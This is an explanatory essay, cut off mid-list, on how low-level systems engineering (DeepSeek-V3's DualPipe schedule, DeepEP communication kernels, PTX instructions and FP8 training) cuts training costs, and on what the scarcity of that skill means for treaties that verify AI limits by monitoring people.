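# Low-Level Systems Engineering in Small AI Labs: How Scarce the Skill Is and What That Means for Treaties That Monitor People

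## How training efficiency is measured and who produces it

A few AI developers with small staffs and relatively few chips have trained language models that come close to the best in the world. These labs credit much of their efficiency to low-level engineering, the code that moves data between chips, rounds numbers and keeps the hardware busy. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, its own staff, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), describe a training run on 2,048 chips and argue that designing models and hardware use together helps smaller teams compete on more equal terms.

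The claim matters outside the industry because some researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing people and tracking where they work, and they could monitor only a limited number of people. If a rare engineering skill lets small teams train strong models cheaply, the people with that skill should be among those monitored. They might be the engineers who make the hardware run fast or the scientists who design the models, and in some labs the same people may do both jobs. Finding out requires splitting the cost of training into its factors and identifying whose work reduces each one.

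### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training sets their values. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeats one step many times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free manual on training with many chips, divides this step into three parts. A forward pass runs a batch of tokens through the layers and produces predictions. A backward pass returns through the layers and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the direction and size of the change that would alter the error most. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters. DeepSeek's batches held about 60 million tokens out of some 14 trillion, which implies more than 200,000 steps.

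Training runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and no single GPU can hold a large model during training. The GPUs must store the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common arrangement. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes of memory. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so a developer needs 81 of them before storing any intermediate results, and thousands to finish training within a few months.

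When training is split across GPUs, they have to exchange data. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text, and after the backward pass the copies average their gradients so that they stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrices inside a layer, which requires an exchange in every layer. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth, so one group of GPUs holds the first few layers, the next group holds the layers after those, and each batch passes from group to group. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government research centre, rank the three by difficulty: data parallelism adds almost no overhead, tensor parallelism should stay inside one machine, and pipeline parallelism needs careful scheduling.

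The scheduling problem is that GPUs sit idle. The last group in a pipeline waits for the first batch to arrive, and the first group then waits for gradients to come back. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble. In a simple schedule, the ratio of idle to useful time is (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of stages and m is the number of small batches per step. With 8 stages and 8 small batches, the GPUs are idle for seven-eighths as long as they work. With 32 small batches, the ratio falls to about 22%. The total batch size limits how large m can be. Giving each GPU several separate slices of the model shrinks the bubble further but increases communication proportionally.

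A mixture-of-experts model needs another kind of exchange, called all-to-all communication. Many of its layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each token requires arithmetic only for the parameters it passes through, the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Because the experts are on different GPUs, every GPU must send its tokens to the chosen experts and get the results back in each of these layers.

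The time an exchange takes can be estimated by dividing the number of bytes by the bandwidth of the link. If the GPUs calculate first and communicate afterwards, the step takes the sum of the two times. If they do both at once, it takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. A good deal of systems engineering consists of trying to achieve this overlap, which can make a step at most twice as fast, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook on scaling models.

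Training efficiency also depends on what happens inside the chip. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a data transfer. Programmers can write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whose compiler turns them into PTX, a lower-level instruction language. Small changes to a kernel can have large effects on its speed. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a plain matrix multiplication ran ten times faster after a two-line change that kept the arithmetic the same but made neighbouring threads of the program read neighbouring memory addresses.

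The last factor in training efficiency is the number format. BF16, the usual choice for training, stores a number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. But fewer bits also mean larger rounding errors, which can make a training run diverge. One of the two common FP8 formats has only seven values between 1 and 2, and the other has three.

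### The arithmetic of GPU-hours

Developers usually state the size of a run in GPU-hours, one GPU working for one hour. The number follows from two formulas, in which a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication:

GPU-hours = total FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Utilisation, often written MFU for model FLOP utilisation, is the share of a chip's rated peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), counts about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This estimate leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama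 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ in a detailed count.

Suppose a hypothetical run trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 2,000 GPUs that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 25% utilisation. The training requires 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each GPU delivers 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP an hour, so the run takes 4 million GPU-hours.

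| Case | Total FLOP | Utilisation | GPU-hours | Days on 2,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 4 million | 83 |
| Utilisation doubled | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 2 million | 42 |
| Active parameters halved | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2 million | 42 |
| Both | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 1 million | 21 |

Doubling utilisation and halving the active parameters have the same effect on the training bill, but only the second changes the model. Doubling utilisation gets the same arithmetic done sooner. Halving the active parameters produces a different model, and somebody has to show by experiment that it is as good as the old one.

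Utilisation also has a ceiling of 100%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so a team that moves from the bottom of that range to the top cuts its GPU-hours to a third. Reductions in the number of operations have no such fixed limit. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all its parameters on every token. The choice of model alone therefore makes almost a tenfold difference, if one accepts their judgement that the two kinds of model perform comparably.

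Labs do not all calculate utilisation the same way, so a gap of a few points between two labs may only reflect a difference in method. To save memory, many teams discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33% when the formula included this repeated work, although the job ran no faster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, which is a fair measure of throughput but does not show how busy the 4-bit circuits are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running but 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts.

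### Two kinds of saving and two occupations

The top and bottom of the fraction correspond to different kinds of work. A team can reduce the number of operations it needs through a better architecture, learning algorithm or set of training data, which people in the field usually credit to research. It can also get more operations per second out of each chip through faster kernels, tighter schedules and communication that overlaps with calculation, which they usually credit to systems work. Low-precision arithmetic counts as getting more from the chip because it raises the chip's peak speed, although keeping an 8-bit run stable is partly a research problem.

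In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same distinction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* between changing a model's architecture and running it more efficiently on the hardware. He calls either kind of improvement a compute multiplier, so a multiplier of 2 gives the same performance for half the money. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of 2 and very occasionally one of 10. He then describes DeepSeek-V3's innovations as "mostly focused on engineering efficiency". His two examples are better handling of the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes, and a more extreme use of mixture-of-experts. Both involve the design of the model, and mixture-of-experts saves money chiefly by reducing the number of operations, so calling an improvement "engineering" does not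 show whose skill produced it.

Infrastructure engineering and research are distinct jobs on paper. An infrastructure engineer makes training and serving (running the finished model for users) fast and reliable on many chips; performance engineers and kernel engineers belong to this group. A research scientist designs and tests architectures, learning algorithms and training data. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook written at Google DeepMind, address the two groups separately in their introduction and then explain why both need the book. They write that most researchers could have ignored the hardware three or four years earlier, but that even small models now run close to its limits. A chip that isn't supplied with data fast enough can drop to a tenth of its rated speed, and a 20% gain on benchmarks is worth nothing if it lowers hardware efficiency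 by 20%. Promising architectures routinely fail because they run badly at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them run well.

The network can also shape the model's design. Hugging Face mentions a rule in DeepSeek-V3's router that sends each token to at most four machines to reduce network traffic. Whoever wrote it needed to understand both the model and the network, and an inspector would not have learned much from that person's job title.

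### What "scarce" can mean

People who call this skill scarce may mean that few people have it, that it takes a long time to learn, or that nothing can replace it. One of these can be true without the others. When a new chip appears, almost nobody knows how to program it well, but experienced programmers may need only months to learn. A skill that takes ten years to master can lose its value within a year if a tool starts doing the job.

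Hugging Face's manual, written in early 2025, contains evidence both for and against the skill being scarce. It describes the knowledge needed to coordinate thousands of GPUs as scattered over disconnected papers and "often private codebases", and says that writing fast CUDA kernels from scratch takes extensive experience. It also says that most of the time readers can reuse kernels other people have written, and that adding one line of code will make PyTorch, a standard programming library, generate decent ones. The manual is free, and Argonne teaches the same methods in a course. Manuals and courses like these spread the part of the skill that can be written down, but tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and which documents do not fully convey, may stay rare for longer.

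Austin and colleagues note that Alex Krizhevsky had to write difficult CUDA code by hand to make an early generation of image-recognition networks fast, and that software libraries made this unnecessary within a couple of years. They accept that the same could happen to everything in their book, but think it more likely that research at the cutting edge will remain tied to the hardware.

If few people have the skill, an inspector has a short list of names to monitor. The list stays accurate only if newcomers need years to catch up, and even then it is of little use if a violator can download the code or have an AI system write it. High pay for infrastructure engineers would be good evidence that few people have the skill today, but much weaker evidence that it takes years to learn or has no substitute.

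### Checking an agreement through people

People-based verification means checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and the monitoring of experts' employment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes the work of national intelligence agencies, and explains that these methods rely on the difficulty large groups have in colluding without a leak. Whistleblowers reveal violations deliberately, while interviewees may reveal them accidentally through inconsistent answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both methods as highly feasible in under a year, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on whistleblowers to report secret training runs and prohibited research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions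 on Frontier AI Research*, notes a precedent for interviews in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. People-based verification matters most for restricted research, meaning research that an agreement would prohibit or monitor, because it can leave so little physical trace. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

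The more people a project involves, the more likely a leak is. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A lean lab has fewer people who could talk, and a government could confine a secret project to a small, vetted and closely watched group. Inspectors also need to know who has the relevant skills so they can decide whom to approach. Scher reports estimates of this population that range from thousands, counting the technical staff of the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone employed by AI chip companies, and considers tens of thousands reasonable. The estimates differ almost entirely because they include different occupations. If infrastructure engineers hold the critical skill, a covert project could hire them unnoticed when the list of monitored people omits them.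 Listing everyone who writes fast GPU code would add many people who have never worked on an advanced AI model. Any such list is also useful only while humans do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, Scher argues, a covert project would need only computing power.

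## DeepSeek-V3: pipeline schedule and communication kernels

The belief that infrastructure engineers hold the critical skill owes much of its popularity to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). The report presents a model that DeepSeek considered comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best available, and puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million. Its long chapter on infrastructure covers 8-bit arithmetic, a pipeline schedule named DualPipe, and a set of kernels for all-to-all communication. The schedule and the kernels both reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for data from other machines.

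### The cluster and the training bill

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, in 256 machines with eight GPUs each. GPUs in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Traffic between machines runs over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia built to comply with American export rules. Zhao and colleagues name two differences. The H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use, and its NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, is 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. In one direction, a GPU can send 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink in theory and about 160 in practice, while its InfiniBand card can send at most 50. A token sent to another machine therefore travels over a link less than a third as fast as NVLink.

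Export rules also limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept it to just over two thousand.

The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training, in which the model learns from general text, accounted for 2.664 million of them. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage, which turns it into a useful assistant, took only 5,000. DeepSeek calculated its dollar figure by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Each trillion tokens of pre-training took the cluster 3.7 days, so the 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days.

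These numbers are consistent with the usual arithmetic, though some commentators doubted them. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the reported pre-training hours, each GPU would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate that is roughly a third of the chip's rated BF16 speed. Ben Thompson did a similar calculation in January 2025 in Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, and concluded that the burden of proof lay with the doubters.

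DeepSeek states that the bill excludes earlier research and all the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The final run also doesn't show how many chips the company could use for such trials. SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. If that is right, the 2,048 GPUs in the final run were about 4% of the total, and DeepSeek was short of chips only in comparison with the largest companies.

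### Why experts on other machines cost so much time

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each of those layers processes a token with one shared expert and eight others, which the router picks from a pool of 256. DeepSeek placed the 256 experts on 64 GPUs in eight machines, four experts to a GPU, so most of a token's experts are on other machines.

A rough calculation gives the time this traffic takes. Between layers, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sent each number to the experts in one byte, using its 8-bit format, and brought the results back in two bytes each. A token with experts in four other machines therefore creates about 86 kilobytes of traffic per layer, which an InfiniBand card at full speed carries in 1.7 microseconds. The forward arithmetic for the same token in one layer is about 1.2 billion operations, which an H800 could finish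 in 1.2 microseconds at its rated BF16 speed, though real kernels are slower. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic for the same traffic, but 8-bit multiplication reduces the time the arithmetic takes. DeepSeek put the ratio of calculation to communication at about 1 to 1.

If the GPUs had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent half their time waiting, and DeepSeek would have got the work of about 1,000 GPUs from the 2,048 it paid for. Overlapping the two can save the most time when their ratio is 1 to 1, as it was here.

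DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism, a way of dividing the model that would have sent heavy traffic over NVLink, the link that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Each GPU therefore had to hold whole matrices, which made memory tight. To save memory, DeepSeek's engineers recomputed the results of some operations that took little compute instead of storing them. They kept a running average of the parameters, useful for judging progress, in CPU memory. They also put the model's first and last layers on the same GPUs so that two parts of the model could share one copy of some large tables.

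### How DualPipe hides the traffic

A common pipeline schedule before DualPipe was 1F1B, short for "one forward, one backward". After a warm-up period, each group of GPUs alternates between a forward pass for one small batch and a backward pass for another. This saves memory because the GPUs can discard a batch's intermediate results once its backward pass is done, but they are still idle at the beginning and end of each training step.

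DualPipe builds on an improvement described in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, from Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singaporean company Sea. The backward pass through each layer computes one gradient for the layer's input and another for its weights. The preceding pipeline stage can't continue without the input gradient, but the weight gradient isn't needed until the optimiser runs at the end of the step. Under 1F1B, the preceding stage waited for both. The lab separated the two calculations, so that a GPU could send the input gradient on at once and compute weight gradients when it would otherwise have been idle. *Zero Bubble (Almost) Pipeline Parallelism* reports that, in the lab's experiments, throughput rose by up to 15% over 1F1B with similar memory and by up to 30% with more.

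That schedule fills idle time at the two ends of a step. It does nothing about GPUs that wait for tokens in the middle of one, and DeepSeek designed DualPipe for this purpose. A chunk, in DeepSeek's terms, is the work that one pipeline stage does on one small batch in one direction. DualPipe divides a forward chunk into four components:

1. Attention.
2. Dispatch, which sends the tokens to their experts.
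3. The experts' own calculations.
4. Combine, which brings the results back.

Attention and the expert calculations use the arithmetic circuits, while dispatch and combine use the network. A backward chunk has the same components in reverse order, but DeepSeek also split the chunk's attention and expert calculations into an input part and a weight part, as Sea AI Lab had done.

Within one batch the components have to run in order, because an expert cannot process a token before it arrives, so the GPU needs work from a different batch to fill the wait. DualPipe therefore pairs a forward chunk of one batch with a backward chunk of another and interleaves their components. While the forward batch's tokens are being sent to the experts, the GPU calculates gradients for the backward batch. When those gradients have to be sent, it returns to the forward batch. This works well only if each transfer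 takes about as long as the calculation it overlaps with, so DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the components and manually set how much of each GPU would handle communication and how much would handle calculation. According to the company, all of the expert traffic and the transfers between pipeline stages then overlap fully with calculation.

The "dual" in the name refers to batches entering the pipeline from both ends. With 16 groups of GPUs, group 1 holds both the first and the last slice of the model, group 2 holds the second and the second-to-last, and so on, until group 16 holds the same two slices as group 1. Half of the batches enter at group 1 and travel towards group 16, and the other half go the opposite way. Both ends of the pipeline have work from the start, so the warm-up is shorter. Each GPU also handles two independent streams, so it can pair a forward chunk from one with a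 backward chunk from the other.

The pipeline schedule requires a second copy of the model's parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for it because it had already spread the experts, which make up most of the model, over 64 GPUs, so each GPU had few of them to duplicate.

### What the bubble formulas show

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a formula for the idle time per step under each schedule. In the table below, p is the number of pipeline stages, F the time for a forward chunk, B the time for a full backward chunk, W the time for the weight part of a backward chunk, and F&B the time for an overlapped forward and backward chunk. ZB1P is the version of Sea AI Lab's schedule that needs no more memory than 1F1B. The worked figures leave out communication and assume DeepSeek's 16 stages, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3.

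| Schedule | Idle time per step | With 16 stages | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 15 × 3 = 45 | 1 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 × 1 = 15 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 2 |

Most of the reduction in idle time was available before DualPipe existed. Sea AI Lab's schedule cuts the bubble from 45 units to 15, and DualPipe cuts it to 14. But if an overlapped pair takes 5% longer than its arithmetic alone would, the two schedules are about equal.

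Hiding communication saves far more time than shrinking the bubble. DeepSeek's full batch was 15,360 sequences, and dividing 2,048 GPUs into 16 stages puts 128 GPUs in each stage, so each pipeline handles 120 sequences per step. If the sequences pass through one at a time, each GPU processes 120 forward and 120 backward chunks, which take 360 units of calculation. If communication took as long as calculation and didn't overlap with it, each GPU would wait another 360 units. DualPipe therefore saves up to 360 units over ZB1P by hiding communication and one unit by shrinking the bubble.

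DualPipe's overlap may be complete within a pair, but almost a third of a V3 training step measured on the cluster fell outside the pairs. Zhao and colleagues timed the step at 19.93 seconds. The GPUs spent 13.95 seconds, or 70% of the step, on overlapped pairs of forward and backward work. They spent another 3.6 seconds on forward or backward work without a partner, which happens while the pipeline fills and empties. They were idle for 2.06 seconds, or about 10% of the step, compared with the roughly 4% predicted using the simple units. This is probably because chunks without a partner can't overlap their communication with another chunk's computation, so they take longer than the formula allows.

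Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the schedule consists of two mirrored halves, so one can cut it in the middle, keep half the devices and fold each stream back into a V. For a given number of devices, this removes the duplicate parameters. It doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, which is small next to the traffic between experts, and leaves the bubble almost unchanged, at 15 units in the example above. They also showed that the remaining idle time comes partly from tying forward and backward work together. A model without experts on other machines doesn't need to do this and can use a schedule with practically no bubble. Their post came out the same week in February 2025 that DeepSeek released the code for DualPipe, and DeepSeek adopted the change as DualPipeV.

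### Moving a token from one machine to another

The traffic must finish within the limited time DualPipe allows, and the kernels that carry it must leave enough of the GPU free for arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote these kernels itself and designed them together with the router and the network.

NVLink, which connects GPUs within a machine, moves about 3.2 times as much data per second as InfiniBand, which connects the machines. The design therefore aims to send tokens between machines as rarely as possible and to use NVLink for the remaining transfers. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts of each layer into eight sets of 32 and put each set on its own machine. For every token, the router adds up the scores of the two best-matching experts in each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest sums, and picks eight experts from those four. This rule reduces the maximum number of times a token must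 cross the network from eight, when each of its experts is in a different machine, to four.

The token then travels in two stages. Its GPU first sends one copy over InfiniBand to the GPU in the same position on each chosen machine, so GPU 3 of one machine writes to GPU 3 of another. The receiving GPU then passes the token over NVLink to whichever of its neighbours hold the experts. A machine with three of the token's experts therefore still gets only one copy over InfiniBand. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, DeepSeek calculated that a token could go to as many as 13 experts in the same communication time as the eight it actually uses.

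DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute a GPU's programs, for this communication. These 20 units forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it between network buffers and the memory locations where the model expects it, add up the results from different experts, and keep the memory in order as data arrives in pieces. Their matrix circuits sit idle while they do this. DeepSeek gave up 15% of each chip's arithmetic to avoid losing about half of it to waiting. Its engineers still considered this wasteful and asked chip makers to build a separate processor for communication.

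Twenty units are enough only because the kernels split the work finely. GPU threads run in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. In an ordinary kernel all warps do the same work, but DeepSeek used warp specialisation, in which different warps do different tasks at the same time. It grouped the 20 units into ten channels, in which some warps send over InfiniBand, others forward from InfiniBand to NVLink, and others receive from NVLink. When the experts' results are sent back, the tasks run in the opposite direction, and the forwarding and receiving warps also add up the results. The number of warps on each task changes with the load, so that a queue at one point does not hold up the others.

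Communication kernels can also slow down the calculations running alongside them, because all the units of a GPU share one cache, a small store of fast memory. DeepSeek reduced both the kernels' use of this cache and their interference with other units by tuning the size of the pieces in which data travels and using customised PTX instructions.

*DeepEP*, the DeepSeek library that contains the released kernels, reports a test with V3's settings across 64 GPUs in which tokens went out at 51 gigabytes per second and came back at 50, about the maximum of the InfiniBand cards. Part of that speed came from network engineers at Tencent, who contributed changes in April 2025 that raised performance by up to 30%. During training, Zhao and colleagues measured more than 40 gigabytes per second.

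### The claim that DeepSeek bypassed CUDA

DeepSeek's account of its communication kernels mentions PTX in only one sentence. PTX became the best-known part of that work in early 2025 through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions* (2025), which relied on an analysis by the brokerage Mirae Asset Securities Korea. The article attributed a tenfold efficiency advantage over Meta to PTX and many other optimisations. Its headline limits the claim to "some functions", but popular retellings omitted this limit and claimed that DeepSeek had done without Nvidia's software altogether.

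NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that PTX has been part of CUDA from the beginning. Every kernel written in CUDA C++ is compiled to PTX before it becomes machine code. Programmers can also write individual PTX instructions by hand inside a C++ program, using NVIDIA's documentation. NVIDIA advises most developers against this, but accepts that it can be worthwhile in a short piece of code that runs billions of times. A kernel that moves every token through 58 expert layers is a good example. DeepSeek's library requires CUDA to install.

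Thompson claimed more specifically in *Stratechery* that dedicating 20 of the 132 units to communication is impossible in CUDA, and that DeepSeek's engineers had to use the lower-level PTX. But programmers choose how many blocks of threads to start when they launch a CUDA kernel, and a kernel with few blocks occupies few units. Users of DeepSeek's library set the number of units with one line of Python. DeepSeek says it used the custom instructions to reduce cache use and interference.

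DeepSeek later described how its engineers arrived at one of these instructions. Other GPUs constantly write into a GPU's communication buffers, so a kernel has to read them with a load that always fetches the current value. PTX also has a faster load for data that never changes. The engineers tried it on the changing buffers and found a large gain in speed, but the results were sometimes wrong because the GPU could return an outdated copy. They went back to the PTX documentation, noticed that on Hopper chips the cache for read-only data is the same hardware as another cache, and guessed that they could fix the problem with an option that stops the load from keeping a copy there. When they tested the load with this option, the results were correct.

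Nvidia's specification doesn't guarantee that this combination works, which makes it undefined behaviour, and DeepSeek offers only a guess at why it does. The library includes a switch to turn the trick off if it causes errors on a user's chips. Finding the trick took good knowledge of the hardware, a willingness to experiment and probably a cluster for lengthy testing, but copying it takes only one line of code.

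These techniques are useful to anyone who trains a large mixture-of-experts model, though Thompson also argued that this degree of optimisation makes sense only on H800s, which he described as short of memory bandwidth. According to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, the version DeepSeek used has the same memory as an H100, and Nvidia reduced memory bandwidth only in a different version of the card. The real restriction was on NVLink, which explains some of DeepSeek's choices, above all the absence of tensor parallelism. It explains less about the expert traffic, where the slowest link was InfiniBand. An H100 cluster with the same network cards would run into the same limit if the experts were spread over as many machines. Export rules did give DeepSeek a stronger reason to do this work, since it could not simply add GPUs.

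### The knowledge behind each part, and what DeepSeek left out

The pipeline schedule requires the least knowledge of hardware. Its designer has to understand which gradients depend on which, and can work out most of the rest on paper from estimates of how long each chunk takes. The central idea had been published before DeepSeek used it, and people outside the company improved on DualPipe as soon as they had the code. Overlapping calculations with transfers is harder to do without access to the cluster, because someone has to measure each component there and adjust how the GPU is divided between the two until they take the same time.

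An engineer writing the communication kernels must know the network and the inside of the GPU equally well, including the real speed of each link, the route between GPUs in different machines, which cache a given load passes through, and how much one kernel slows down another. Few programmers ever need to know both. The communication kernels are also the part of the work that depends most on access to a large cluster, because a kernel that runs well on two machines may behave differently on eight.

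The schedule and the kernels would not have worked without changes to the model. Limiting each token to four machines restricts which experts it can use, which could have made the model worse. Zhao and colleagues write that they tested how such techniques, including the routing rule, affected accuracy, first in small models and then with minimal tuning in large ones. The load on the experts also has to be even. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the GPU that holds it falls behind and the others wait. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, which can reduce the quality of the model. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's ranking. After every step it slightly lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones, and it kept only a very small penalty as a precaution. The infrastructure therefore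 depended on work that a research scientist would consider a contribution to learning algorithms.

The account is unusually detailed for a commercial company, but it lacked several things that would have helped anyone trying to repeat the work in December 2024. DeepSeek gave no timings with and without DualPipe or the custom kernels, so outsiders could not tell how much time each one saved. It did not identify the PTX instructions or give the sizes of the chunks in which data is sent. It said its engineers had built the underlying training framework, HAI-LLM, "from the ground up", but left most of it undescribed. The infrastructure chapter also omits how many people worked on the infrastructure, how many months they needed and which designs failed, although these facts would be the most useful for judging how scarce the skill is.

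DeepSeek filled some of the gaps with code it released in early 2025. *DualPipe* contains the schedule and refers to recorded timings of the overlap. *DeepEP* contains the kernels, with a warning that they may differ slightly from those in the original description. DeepEP's default settings suit DeepSeek's own cluster, and the company advises other users to run the tuning tests on theirs. *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes how the American AI company Nous Research built DeepEP into its own training software and found that, even with this code, spreading experts over several machines "looked simple on paper" but was not simple in practice.

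Some of the expertise has since lost its value. In 2026 DeepSeek rewrote the library on top of NCCL, Nvidia's standard software for communication between GPUs. For training a model like V3, the new version uses four to six streaming multiprocessors instead of 24, at the same speed or better. The switch for the risky PTX instruction now applies only to the older methods. The library also uses the model's settings to calculate how many multiprocessors to reserve, which engineers previously had to find by tuning on each cluster.

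## DeepSeek-V3: training in 8-bit arithmetic

DualPipe and the communication kernels kept the GPUs' arithmetic circuits busy. To speed up the arithmetic, DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8. Zhao and colleagues write that no open large model had used FP8 for training before V3, although Nvidia's software had supported the format for some time. The difficulty was keeping a long training run accurate with so few bits.

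### What 8 bits save, and how one outlier spoils them

FP8 doubles a chip's peak speed compared with BF16. It also halves the memory taken by activations, the intermediate results that a GPU saves in the forward pass and needs again in the backward pass, and halves the traffic from sending tokens to their experts. But the optimiser still needs a more precise copy of each parameter, because a single training step often changes a parameter by far less than the gap between two neighbouring 8-bit numbers.

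DeepSeek used the E4M3 format, which has four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest positive value is 1/512. Many numbers in a model lie outside that range or cluster near the bottom of it. Software therefore divides a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights) by a scale that brings its largest value to 448, and multiplies by the same scale afterwards. The usual practice was to use one scale for the whole tensor.

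If a tensor contains the values 0.003, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.018 and one outlier of 4,480, the scale has to be 10. This shrinks the four small values to between 0.0003 and 0.0018, where the only nearby 8-bit numbers are 0 and 1/512 (about 0.00195). If the small values have their own block, the scale depends on 0.018 instead, and they spread over the upper part of the range.

| Original value | After FP8, one scale for the tensor | After FP8, a scale for each block |
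|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 0.0029 |
| 0.007 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| 0.012 | 0.0195 | 0.0116 |
| 0.018 | 0.0195 | 0.0180 |
| 4,480 (in another block) | 4,480 | 4,480 |

With one scale, two values become zero and the other two become identical, while a scale for each block keeps the largest error below 4%. The outlier in this example is extreme, but milder ones also cause errors. Values below about 1/29,000 of the largest begin to lose precision in E4M3, and values below about 1/460,000 of it become zero.

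Researchers had worked on this for years before V3. At the British chip company Graphcore, Perez, Zhang and colleagues kept one scale per tensor and updated it continually, in models of 111 million to 70 billion parameters (*Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point*, 2023). *FP8-LM* (2023) dealt with a related problem in gradients. Averaging them over many GPUs involves a division that can make small gradients too small for the 8-bit format to represent. Many teams also used a second format for gradients, E5M2, which has a wider range but one bit less precision.

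### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek made the groups that share a scale much smaller. For activations, each group is a 1 × 128 tile, or 128 consecutive numbers from one token. A V3 token's 7,168 numbers fill 56 tiles, and an outlier can spoil at most the 127 other values in its tile. Weights have one scale per 128 × 128 block. DeepSeek computed every scale from the current values, whereas some earlier systems estimated scales from the maxima of previous steps.

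Small groups also removed the need for E5M2. The spread within 128 neighbouring numbers is usually modest, so E5M2's extra range is worth less than E4M3's extra bit of precision. DeepSeek therefore used E4M3 for everything, including gradients. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of 8-bit training stability, calls V3 the first work its authors knew of to use E4M3 in the backward pass. It also notes that the finest scaling in the earlier work it cites was one scale per row.

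The forward multiplication for each layer of weights and the two backward ones, for the input and weight gradients, all ran in FP8. DeepSeek kept several components in BF16 or 32-bit precision because they are sensitive to rounding or cheap to run anyway:

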